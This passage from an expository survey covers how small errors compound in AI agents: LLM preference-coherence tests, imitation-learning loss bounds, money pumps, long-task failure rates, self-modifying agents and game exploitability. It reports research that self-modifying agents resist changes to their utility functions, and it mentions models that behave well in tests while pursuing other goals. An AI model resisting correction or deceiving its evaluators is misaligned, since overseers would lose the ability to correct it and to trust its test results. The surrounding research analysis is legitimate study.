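Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't. Telling a model to pretend to be angry or afraid lowered its score modestly, and stronger wording lowered it more.

For comparison, a model that picked A or B at random would pass half of the completeness and independence checks and three quarters of the transitivity checks, since only two of the eight possible answer patterns for three options form a cycle. The continuity and independence prompts also included an instruction for the model to maximise its money, so a model can pass those checks by calculating correctly, whatever its own preferences are. However, Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models tended to maximise expected money in later tasks without that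 instruction.

The completeness test also doesn't detect Thornley's gaps. An agent with a gap between the egg and the album could choose the egg every time and get a perfect score. To find the gap, one would have to add a dollar to the album and see whether the choice changed, then try larger sums. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) gives "completeness" yet another meaning, the probability that a model's answer is one of the options offered, so a model that chose among them at random would score perfectly.

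In other experiments, Tak and colleagues asked models for the highest price they would pay for items such as a mug, and the lowest price at which they would sell the same items. For every model tested, the average selling price was below the average buying price. A trader could exploit this inconsistency by selling a model the whole set of items and buying it back for less. People usually do the opposite, asking more for things they own than they would pay for them.

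*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of moral choices each. The sets varied in how serious the cases were and the order of presentation. A single ranking of moral principles fitted the models' majority choices in 36 of the 60 sets. The models followed the ranking decisively in only eight sets, choosing the higher principle at least nine times out of ten. GPT-5.2 did best, with a consistent ranking in ten of its 12 sets and a decisive one in six. No model had a consistent ranking in all 12, so whether a model passes can depend on which cases the tester picks and their order.

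## Small errors added up over many decisions

A one-cent mistake repeated over a thousand decisions costs $10. The total can be much larger if a mistake puts the agent in a position where it makes more mistakes or can no longer do well. How fast the losses grow depends mainly on whether the agent can recover.

### Losses that simply add up

Small errors do the least damage for an ε-optimiser, an agent whose every choice is within ε of the best. Suppose each move a chess player makes lowers their chance of winning, assuming perfect play afterwards, by at most one percentage point. After forty moves they have lost at most forty points. In general, an ε-optimiser loses at most εH over H decisions, or at most ε/(1−γ) with a discount factor γ. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the discounted bound is 1, out of a possible 100 if the reward at each step is at most 1.

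These bounds hold only if ε includes the effect of each choice on the future. A move that wins a pawn but lets the opponent force checkmate is a huge error.

An agent usually has to estimate how good a position is. A greedy agent adds each action's immediate reward to the estimated value of the next position, discounted by a factor γ, and picks the action with the highest total. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that if every estimate is within ε of the true value, the greedy agent loses at most 2γε/(1−γ) compared with an optimal agent. The agent may overestimate one position by ε and underestimate another by ε, so each choice can be up to 2γε worse than the best one. Adding up these losses over all future choices, with each step discounted by γ, gives the bound.

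An agent can lose this much. Suppose it can stay where it is for a fee of just under 1.98 cents a day, or move for free to a place where it will never pay anything. It cares only about these fees, so both places have a true value of zero. It overestimates the value of its current place by one cent and underestimates the other's by the same amount. With γ = 0.99, moving seems to be worth −0.99 cents. At a fee of exactly 1.98 cents, staying would seem to be worth −1.98 + 0.99 = −0.99 cents as well. The actual fee is slightly lower, so the agent stays every day, and the one-cent errors lead it to pay discounted fees that add up to almost 198 cents.

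*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates the bound with the same numbers as percentages, where a 1% error in the estimates reduces the value by at most 198%. But if rewards can't be negative, no agent can lose more than 100%, so the bound gives no information. With γ = 0.99, it is informative only when the estimates are accurate to within about 0.5% of the maximum value.

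### Mistakes with no way back

Losses grow faster when one mistake makes every later decision worse. The standard example is behaviour cloning, which trains an imitator to predict an expert's actions from recordings. A car trained on recordings of careful drivers may drift towards the edge of the road. The drivers never went there, so the recordings don't show how to get back.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) give a short derivation of the resulting loss in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. Suppose an imitator acts over H steps, errs with probability ε at each step, and earns a reward of 1 per step until its first mistake and nothing from then on. The probability that its first mistake comes at step t is ε(1−ε)^(t−1), and it then loses the reward for the remaining H − t + 1 steps. Summed over all steps, the expected loss is about εH²/2 when εH is small, and it can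 never exceed H. The table shows the loss for ε = 0.001.

| Steps | Each mistake costs one step | The first mistake costs all remaining steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

For any fixed horizon, the loss still grows smoothly with the error rate, but keeping it constant over ten times as many steps requires an error rate a hundred times lower. In *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, Xu, Li and Yu (2019) prove a bound for behaviour cloning with discounting that grows as 1/(1−γ)², so raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the bound a hundred times larger. Losses can grow even faster, sometimes exponentially, when errors change the agent itself.

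One remedy is to let the imitator act, ask the expert what to do in the situations it gets into, and train it on the answers. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced a method of this kind, called DAgger, under which the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to the horizon. This helps if the expert could recover from the imitator's mistakes. If one wrong action can forfeit all the remaining reward, even if the expert then takes over, the loss again grows with the square of the horizon. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that in the worst case no learner can avoid this, even one that can consult the expert throughout training, because it has to guess in situations that never came up in training.

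Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, remove much of the dependence on the horizon by changing the training loss. The older analysis limits the imitator's average error rate per step, then multiplies by H to cover the whole episode. Foster and colleagues use the logarithmic loss, which is also used to train language models to predict text. It penalises the imitator more when it assigned a lower probability to the expert's action. They show that training with this loss directly limits the probability that the imitator departs from the expert anywhere in the episode. A departure can reduce the total reward by at most R, the maximum for an episode, so the extra factor of H disappears.

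Their bound on the loss is 8R × ln(2N/d)/n, where R is the largest possible total reward in an episode, N is the number of policies (rules for acting) that the imitator could learn, n is the number of recordings and d is the probability that the guarantee fails. With a million policies, 1,000 recordings and 99% confidence, the loss is at most about 15% of R, regardless of the episode's length. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, then R equals the number of steps, H, and the bound grows in proportion to H instead of H².

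The result requires the total reward to be bounded, the expert's policy to be one the imitator could learn, and the expert to always act the same way in the same situation. The imitator must also use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If it can learn a separate rule for each step, the number of possible policies grows exponentially with H, and the quadratic loss returns. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that this loss is unavoidable in that case.

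The condition on the expert is the hardest to meet for language models, because people continue the same sentence in many different ways. When the expert acts partly at random, the loss can shrink as slowly as 1/√n, where n is the number of recordings. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, a task ten times longer can then require a hundred times as many recordings to keep the loss the same.

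Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider. With rewards scaled so that episodes of different lengths were comparable, the imitators did no worse in longer episodes. Results for text generation were similar but less clear.

### Repeated money pumps

Losses from incoherent preferences add up if someone keeps exploiting them. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, each by more than a cent. It owns A, and a trader offers to swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A, charging a cent each time. A naive agent, which considers only the current offer, accepts all three and ends up with A again, three cents poorer. After a thousand trades it has lost $10. If it instead pays 1% of its wealth each time, it has 37% left after a hundred trades and almost nothing after a thousand.

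An agent that plans ahead can avoid completing the cycle. It knows that if it accepts C, it will then pay for A, and so end up with A and three cents poorer. If refusing C ends the trading, the agent does better to keep B, which it prefers to A and which cost only one cent. It therefore buys B and stops there.

But planning ahead fails if the trader keeps making offers after a refusal. Suppose there will be exactly three offers, and each time the trader offers whatever the agent prefers to its current item. The agent will accept the last offer, whatever it holds. If it refuses the second offer, it will finish one place earlier in the circle, with an item it likes less, so it accepts that offer too. At the first offer, accepting leads to A for three cents and refusing leads to C for two. The agent prefers A to C by more than a cent, so it accepts and loses three cents. The same reasoning applies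 to any number of offers, so the planner loses as much as the naive agent.

Memory protects an agent more reliably. An agent that refuses to pay for something it gave up earlier will buy B and C but won't buy back A, so it loses two cents however long the trader persists. An agent can also stop trading after losing some fixed amount, which requires only a record of its losses and no insight into its own preferences.

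A language model that starts each conversation with no memory of the others is in the naive agent's position, unless its operator keeps that record. At the average sure losses that Andrews and Sarkar measured, a thousand $1 books in separate conversations would cost the operator $2.10 with GPT-OSS-120B and $199 with Mistral Small 3.2. But the bettor has to find these books and be able to come back for each one. A logical inductor has stronger protection, since every polynomial-time trader's total winnings are limited.

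### Chains of inference

Small doubts also add up in reasoning. An agent's doubt about a claim is 1 minus the probability it assigns to the claim. If the agent is coherent, its doubt about a conclusion is at most the sum of its doubts about the premises. This rule goes back to work by Patrick Suppes and Ernest Adams in the 1960s and 1970s. Dragonevskiy extends it to agents that violate it by up to δ in each inference. If every step uses the previous conclusion and at most m other premises, each with a doubt of at most ε, doubt grows by at most mε + δ per step.

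Suppose a parcel travels through a series of depots, and an agent is 99% sure that it reached the first on time. For each later depot, the agent is 99% sure that if the parcel was on time at the previous one, it will be on time there too. Here m = 1 and ε = 0.01. If the agent is coherent, its doubt that the parcel will be on time at the tenth later depot is at most 0.01 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.11. If delays are independent, the correct figure is about 0.105, so the bound is nearly exact. With δ = 0.005, the bound rises to 0.16. With a hundred later depots instead of ten, it is 1.51, which rules nothing out because no probability can exceed 1.

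Incoherence can add doubt even when every extra premise is certain. In this example, each inference links three claims, so an agent with GPT-OSS-120B's average sure loss of 0.0021 can violate the rule by up to 0.0063. Over a hundred steps, the extra doubt can reach 0.63. It grows linearly, much more slowly than the imitator's loss, which grows quadratically.

Dragonevskiy also argues that a bettor can profit if the agent is too confident of the final conclusion. This argument requires the premises to set an upper limit on the conclusion's probability, and they often don't. A parcel can be late at the third depot and still reach the last one on time, so an agent can coherently be surer of the conclusion than of the steps leading to it. A language model can likewise carry a wrong intermediate result forward without losing confidence in its final answer.

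### Success on longer tasks

If a model gets each step right with probability p and any mistake ruins the task, it completes H steps with probability p^H. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to calculate the task length at which the success rate falls to a given level. With 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps. Raising accuracy to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, gives it the same chance of completing 693 steps, ten times as many.

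They then tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of many five-letter words. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns, far short of 69.

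This was partly because mistakes caused more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even in models with over 200 billion parameters that did almost perfectly when the earlier answers were all correct. As with the car at the edge of the road, the model's own errors put it in a situation where it performs worse.

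Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when all the earlier answers were wrong. Reasoning models could also handle many more steps in a single turn. At 80% accuracy or better, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the error rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps. These are 2025 models, so the figures are out of date, and simple addition involves few of the difficulties of real work.

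*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) analysed data from the research organisation METR on 170 more realistic tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. Ord modelled an agent's risk of failure as constant for each minute a person would need to do the task, and found that this fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of success on a one-hour task has an 80% chance on a task of about 19 minutes, and a 99% chance only on a task of less than one minute. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% chance of success on 59-minute tasks and an 80% chance on 15-minute tasks.

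Later analyses suggested that the risk falls as a task goes on, and Ord came to agree. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that we can't infer this from METR's success curves. Suppose an agent has a 1% risk of failure per minute on half of all tasks and a 10% risk on the other half. It succeeds on 63% of ten-minute tasks and 47% of twenty-minute tasks. If every task had the same constant risk, a 63% success rate at ten minutes would imply 39% at twenty. The risk therefore appears to fall with time, although it is constant within each task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote.

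If the risk of failure is constant within each task, and tasks of all lengths have the same mix of difficulty, then all four runs of a task should succeed half the time at a quarter of the length at which a single run does. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the single-run length was only 2.3 to 2.4 times the four-run length. This suggests that the risk rises during a task, the opposite of the earlier conclusion.

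This reasoning also assumes that the first steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this in four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps and comparing accuracy on the steps both versions shared. Accuracy was lower in the longer version every time. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop.

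The error rate ε can depend on the horizon H, whereas the εH and εH² formulas treat it as fixed. Suppose a model has an error rate of 0.001 per step on a 100-step task, and so a 90% chance of success. On a 200-step task, its chance would be 82% at the same error rate, but 67% if the longer task doubled the error rate. A tester who measures accuracy only on short tasks will then overestimate the model's chance of success on long ones.

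### Random and systematic errors

Repeated attempts can help if errors are random, but not if they are systematic. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides models' errors into bias, which is the same in every attempt, and variance, which differs between attempts. It calls the share due to variance "error-incoherence", which is unrelated to the coherence of probabilities. Suppose the correct answer is A. A model that always answers B has an error-incoherence of 0. A model that answers A half the time and divides the rest evenly among B, C and D has an error-incoherence of two thirds, if we measure error by squared differences.

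Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on programming tasks and on questions about science, general knowledge and safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The share of error that was random rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions take longer, so they also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had a higher share of random error than the shorter half, but about the same accuracy.

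Simple accumulation would not produce this. If each of H steps added the same bias and an independent random error, squared bias would grow as H² and variance only as H, so the random share of the error would fall as H grew. One possible explanation is that small random differences early on make the attempts diverge. Another is that longer reasoning can make more of the wrong answers look defensible, which would be a property of the questions rather than the models.

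The effect of model size was mixed. Among the Qwen3 models, the random share of error fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the data were noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimisation procedure step by step, and the larger networks reduced bias faster than variance. From these results they argued that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

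The post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the paper measures what share of a model's error is random, not how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 makes very few errors, but almost all of its error is random. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything scores as perfectly consistent. The post also argues that larger models were no less consistent than smaller ones in most of the experiments, and that the results don't support predictions about superintelligent systems. It accepts that the random share rises with task length.

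One of the researchers replied and accepted some of these points, conceding that "coherence" was a confusing name for whether errors agree across attempts and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between incoherence and model intelligence "inconsistent" and describe the rise in incoherence with task length as their most robust finding. They still count the results as evidence for the industrial-accident view.

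That evidence is weak for the case that most worries the critics, a model that behaves well in tests while pursuing another goal, because the method requires a known right answer and such a model would give that answer. The results are more useful for reducing ordinary errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. An agent can use averaging where it can try again, but not after it has sent an email or deleted a file.

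## Goal preservation in agents that can modify themselves

An agent that rewrites its own program may be unable to undo the change, because the new program makes its decisions from then on. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that intelligent agents will protect their goals from such changes, since an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self still pursues it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into a theorem about perfect optimisers.

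### The exact theorem

At each step in the model, the agent acts and chooses the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that it will use at the next step, which can be its current policy or a different one. It then receives an observation, and the chosen policy takes effect. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, discounted by a factor of γ per step, so total utility is at most 1/(1−γ). Changing policy does not directly affect utility.

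Suppose a chess program finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future. A "hedonistic" agent evaluates each future outcome with the utility function it will have at that time, so it makes the change and stops trying to win at chess. An "ignorant" agent assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions, so it is indifferent to the change and may damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent predicts how its successor will act and judges the results by its current utility function. It does not make the change because its successor would lose at chess.

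Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also chooses optimal actions by the standard of the original utility function. The agent therefore loses nothing by being able to rewrite itself. The proof is by contradiction. If the agent chose a successor policy that would act suboptimally after some possible observation, it could have taken the same action in the world and kept its original policy, which would have had a higher expected value. This contradicts the assumption that it chose optimally. The same argument applies to each later choice of successor.

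A realistic agent may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to run faster. Bill Hibbard had already shown in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent keeps its utility function if it modifies itself only when doing so is strictly better. Everitt and colleagues' theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the philosophical argument behind the theorem. They argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has a reason to pursue it. Their argument doesn't affect the theorem, which assumes that the agent maximises its current utility function when it decides whether to change.

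### Four kinds of imperfection

Tětek and colleagues keep this model but let the agent be imperfect in four ways. They bound how much an agent can lose from step t onwards, valued at step t. The examples use ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. With this γ, an agent can earn at most 10 from any step onwards.

| Imperfection | Largest loss from step t onwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal choice | min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)) | 0.01 at step 1, 10 from step 67 |
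| Slightly wrong utility function | 2ε/(1−γ) | 0.2 |
| Slightly wrong beliefs | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) | 1.65 |
| Discount factor γ instead of the correct, higher γ\* | about (2(γ\*)^k − 1)/(1−γ\*), where k = −1/log₂γ | 0.84 if γ\* = 0.91 |

For the utility function, ε is the largest error in the utility of any situation. For beliefs, it is the largest error in the probability of any event at the next step. Errors in beliefs do more damage because they build up as the agent looks further ahead. Its forecast for j steps ahead can be off by 1 − (1−ε)^j. With ε = 0.01, that is 1% for one step but 63% for a hundred. The bound multiplies each step's error by that step's discount, adds up the results, and doubles the total, as in the two-action example.

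In the last row, k is the number of steps that carry half of the agent's total weight, about 6.6 for γ = 0.9. An agent with this discount factor would give up everything after those steps to get everything during them. If the correct discount factor is 0.91, the later steps should carry 54% of the weight, and the exchange loses about 8% of the possible total of 11.1. If it is 0.99, the later steps should carry 94%, and the exchange loses 87% of the possible total of 100.

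Being able to rewrite itself does not increase the most that an agent with any of the last three faults can lose, because the exact theorem still holds when outcomes are measured by the agent's own slightly wrong standard.

Random errors are not much safer here than worst-case errors. Tětek and colleagues show that if each utility is off by ε in a random direction, the average loss can be ε/(2(1−γ)), a quarter of the worst-case bound.

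### How a small loss grows

An agent that chooses suboptimally can do much worse than an optimal one. Tětek and colleagues define the value of an agent's choice to include the effects of all its successors' mistakes. An ε-optimiser at step 1 therefore has a total expected shortfall of at most ε, as valued at step 1.

Suppose the agent acts perfectly at step 1, so its shortfall of ε = 0.01 comes entirely from later steps. Seen from step 1, a loss that begins at step 2 is multiplied by the discount factor γ = 0.9, so the shortfall at step 2 can be 0.01/0.9, or about 0.0111. If the successor also acts perfectly at step 2, the shortfall at step 3 can be about 0.0123. If this continues, the possible shortfall grows by about 11% per step and is ε/γ^(t−1) at step t.

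The shortfall can pass 0.1 at step 23 and 1 at step 45. At step 67 it can reach the ceiling of 10, which means that the agent earns nothing from then on. Tětek and colleagues construct an agent whose shortfall does reach the ceiling. Each of its policies specifies the next one in a list. With these numbers, the first 66 policies choose an action worth 1, and all the later ones choose an action worth 0. The loss from step 67 onwards is 10 when valued at that step, but only 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096, when valued at step 1, so the agent qualifies as a 0.01-optimiser at the start.

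A fixed program could also work well for 66 steps and then fail. Tětek and colleagues rule this out by assuming that an agent that can't rewrite itself stays within ε of the best at every step. Self-modification can break this guarantee, which covers only the original policy, because that policy is no longer running at step 67. If every successor were also within ε of the best when it took over, the loss would never exceed ε.

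Making ε smaller does little to delay the failure. With ε = 0.001, the bound reaches its ceiling at step 89, only 22 steps later. At any fixed step, the bound shrinks in proportion to ε, so the degradation is smooth. But however small ε is, there is some step after which the agent may be worthless.

The bound is also only an average over what the agent might observe. Suppose a signal has a 0.1% chance of appearing at step 1, and the agent switches to a policy that earns nothing from step 2 onward if the signal appears. The agent's expected loss at step 1 is only 0.009, even though it fails completely whenever the signal appears.

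### What the growth depends on

In slides about the paper, Tětek and colleagues call exponential discounting "the culprit". If the designers really care less about later steps, the loss never matters more to them than 0.01 does at step 1. The loss becomes a problem if they discount only for convenience, perhaps because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and care about step 67 as much as step 1. Without discounting, over a fixed number of steps, the shortfall can't grow past ε, because the loss from any later step onwards is part of a total that is at most ε. More patient agents also deteriorate more slowly. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound doesn't reach its ceiling, now 100, until step 918.

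The exponential growth is also a worst case, in which the agent delays all its mistakes and then makes them together. An agent that loses 0.001 at every step starts with the same shortfall of 0.01, which never grows. Tětek and colleagues expect more realistic models of error to lead to exponential growth too, but they have no average-case result for suboptimal choice.

They also assume that the agent can switch to any policy at any time. A real system would have fewer options, though they argue that many small changes might eventually have the same effect.

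Finally, nobody corrects the agent from outside. If overseers checked it every ten steps and brought it back to within 0.01 of the best, its average shortfall would never exceed about 0.026. But Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist changes to its utility function even when the designers got that function wrong. It may also remove its own tendency to explore or to learn new values if that tendency lowers its expected utility.

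### Testing each successor

Later theory replaces the agent's own judgement with tests that a successor must pass. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that reliable tests of single updates don't guarantee a good result over many updates. The test counts how many tasks a program solves within a time limit, while the true score counts how many it solves eventually. Suppose a program can solve 100 tasks, but none within the time limit. Each update brings one slow task within the limit and leaves the program unable to solve another. After 50 updates, the test score has risen from 0 to 50, while the true score has fallen from 100 to 50. A test with a longer time limit would have revealed the decline.

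*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives a more encouraging result for changes to an agent's harness, the software around a model. Its rule accepts a change only if tests show an improvement of at least a set margin after allowing for sampling error. If the kinds of task stay the same and the error probabilities of all the tests add up to a small number, the chance of any wrong acceptance during a finite run is also small. Without such an error, every accepted change raises the true score by at least the margin. With a margin of 0.02, an agent that starts at 0.70 out of 1 can therefore accept at most 15 changes.

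Everitt and colleagues also take the agent's beliefs as given, whereas real systems learn from limited data. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) considers agents that can change how they learn. For these agents, the usual guarantees that learning will carry over to new data hold exactly when there is a fixed limit on the capacity of the whole family of models the agent could ever switch to. Capacity is roughly how well a family of models can fit arbitrary data.

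### Self-modification in trained systems

The exact theorem assumes that the agent can predict how a change to itself will affect its later behaviour. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, doesn't do this. It estimates the value of each action as if the agent will act optimally afterwards.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tested this in a small simulated world where an agent could earn a reward of 50 by reaching gold. On the way it could drink whisky for a reward of 5, but it would then move at random 90% of the time. An agent trained with Q-learning drank the whisky. One trained with Sarsa, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, learned to avoid the whisky.

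*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that a version of Sarsa ignores modifications to its actions, just as Q-learning does, if it learns from the next action it intended instead of the one it took. The relevant difference between standard Sarsa and Q-learning is therefore not the usual explanation, that Sarsa learns about the policy it is following and Q-learning about the best possible policy. Agents that ignore modifications don't avoid damaging themselves, but they also have no incentive to resist a supervisor who overrides them.

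*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) reports the closest test on language models. Six models from 2024 and 2025 repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each model tested its drafts in trial conversations and decided when to stop. For five of the models, Stroganov then took runs in which the model's task was to create a better version of itself. The model, under its earlier prompt, compared answers produced with the earlier and later prompts without knowing which was which. A preference counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped.

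A perfect realistic agent would never adopt a successor that it judged to be worse. GPT-5.1 judged its successors worse in eight comparisons, better in three and no different in seven. This is weak evidence of deterioration, since a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would occur by chance about 23% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the successor in seven of ten comparisons and the earlier version in one. GPT-4o had no consistent preference in any of its 20 comparisons, although one of its runs went through 101 versions.

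These comparisons don't show whether losses grow, because they compare each prompt with the one just before it rather than with the original. After more than 100 rewrites, the prompts still listed honesty, clarity and curiosity among the models' values, but this doesn't show whether the models acted on them.

Stated values can also change when an agent is free to edit them. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), coding agents started with different sets of values. When they could revise these values, the gap between the highest and lowest average scores was a third as large as when the values were fixed. On a preliminary reading, the revised values had become longer and more specific to the task.

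Changes to a model's weights can affect its behaviour without any decision to change its goals. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that models became less safe after training on data they had generated themselves, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. *SEABench* (2026) objects that comparing agents before and after such changes doesn't establish which failures the changes caused.

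Undoing a change may also be harder than the theory suggests. In a small experiment, *Layered Mutability* (2026) edited the self-descriptions of two language models, let them build up 50 memories, and then restored the original descriptions. The restoration reduced the textual difference between the models' answers and their original answers by only about 2%. The accumulated memories may explain this, in which case overseers would have to restore an agent's memory as well as its instructions.

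## Strong average play and worst-case losses in zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, one player wins exactly what the other loses. How much a mistake hurts a player therefore depends on whether the opponent can exploit it. An agent can beat nearly every opponent it meets and still lose almost every game to one that has found its weakness.

### The minimax theorem

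John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928. It covers two-player zero-sum games with finitely many strategies, and it lets the players choose among these at random. Let u(p, q) be the first player's average winnings when the first player uses strategy p and the second uses q. The theorem is that

max over p of [min over q of u(p, q)] = min over q of [max over p of u(p, q)].

Both sides equal a number v, the value of the game. The first player has a strategy that wins at least v on average against every opponent, and the second has one that limits the first player's average winnings to v, whatever the first player does. These two strategies form an equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

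A strategy's exploitability is how far its average payoff falls below the game's value when the opponent plays the best response to it. It is similar to the sure loss in betting, which is the most that a bettor can take. In rock-paper-scissors for a dollar a game, the value is zero, and playing each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero. If a player instead chooses rock 36% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 31%, an opponent who always plays paper wins 36% of the games and loses 31%, earning an average of 5 cents a game. The opponent would lose 2 cents a game by always playing rock and 3 cents by always playing scissors, so paper is the best response and the player's exploitability is 5 cents a game.

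A strategy that moves a total probability of δ away from an equilibrium strategy loses at most δ times the gap between the best and worst payoffs. Here about 2.67% of the probability has moved to rock and the payoffs range from −$1 to $1, so the bound is 5.3 cents.

In an ε-equilibrium, neither player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. Let u be the first player's average winnings in such an equilibrium. The second player's best reply lowers this to no less than u − ε, and the first player's best reply raises it to no more than u + ε. The value v lies between these two results, so the two strategies' exploitabilities add up to at most 2ε. An agent that uses both strategies, taking each seat half the time, therefore loses at most ε per game on average to any opponent. This guarantee doesn't extend to games that are not zero-sum.

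In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who always plays paper would lose every game to someone who always played scissors. The equilibrium strategy wins nothing on average from such bad players. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) points out that it only ties, on average, with an opponent who always plays rock.

### What self-play guarantees

Many game programs learn by playing against copies of themselves, and some forms of this self-play lead to equilibrium. Suppose that over many games neither player could have won more than r extra per game by using the best single strategy in hindsight. Then no opponent can win more than 2r above the game's value against the average of either player's past strategies, by the same argument as for an ε-equilibrium. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the standard method for poker, drives r towards zero by tracking regret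 at every decision point.

Other forms of self-play can cycle. A program that always learned the best reply to its latest version would go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version would always beat the previous one but lose every game to some other opponent.

Developers usually measure a program's strength by its results against other programs and people, but a program with strong results can still have a large weakness. Suppose a program loses whenever a certain kind of position arises, but typical opponents reach such a position in only one game in 10,000. The weakness lowers its win rate against them by at most 0.01 percentage points, but an opponent who can steer every game into that position will win every time. The approximate minimax theorem applies to this program too, but with a very large ε, which developers can't infer from its win rate.

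### A poker strategy with measured exploitability

Heads-up limit hold'em is two-player poker with fixed bet sizes. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) presented a nearly perfect strategy for it, called Cepheus. Computing the strategy took 68.5 days on 200 computers, using a faster variant of CFR. Its exploitability is 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the forced bet that sets the stakes) per hand. With a $1 big blind, a perfect opponent would win about $1 per thousand hands on average.

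Bowling and colleagues imagined such an opponent playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. Over those 61 million hands, the opponent would win about $60,000 on average, but luck would typically shift the result by about $39,000 either way, so the opponent would still have more than a one-in-twenty chance of losing money overall.

Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) then compared older programs' exploitability with their losses in matches against Cepheus. The table gives both in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

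| Program | Loss to its best opponent | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27.4 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 |
| Cepheus | 1 | 0 |

Hyperborean improved every year in match play, but its exploitability rose by two thirds in 2009, when its developers began solving a more detailed model of the game in separate pieces, a method with no worst-case guarantee. That year's program would have lost 23 times as much to the opponent best able to exploit it as it lost to Cepheus, which plays almost perfectly. A nearly perfect strategy limits its user's losses but does little to exploit the other player's weaknesses, so a narrow loss to one is poor evidence that a program is hard to exploit.

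### Why exploitability is hard to compute

To calculate a poker program's exploitability, a computer must find the best reply to it at every point in the game, accounting for every hand the program might hold. Limit hold'em has about 9 × 10¹⁷ possible game states. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) estimated that visiting each state once would take ten years at three billion states per second.

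Johanson and colleagues made the calculation feasible by organising it around what both players can see. A player can hold up to 1,326 different pairs of cards, but the opponent can't tell these apart, so the calculation can look up the probabilities of the opponent's actions once for all of them. They estimated that this alone made the calculation about 110 times faster. They saved more time by sorting hands by strength instead of comparing every pair, treating equivalent suits as the same, and running parts of the calculation in parallel.

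These savings are far too small for no-limit hold'em, where players choose the size of their bets and there can be more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Theory offers some help. *DeepStack* (2017) describes a program that recomputes its strategy as a hand goes on, using estimates of how much later positions are worth. After d recomputations its exploitability is at most

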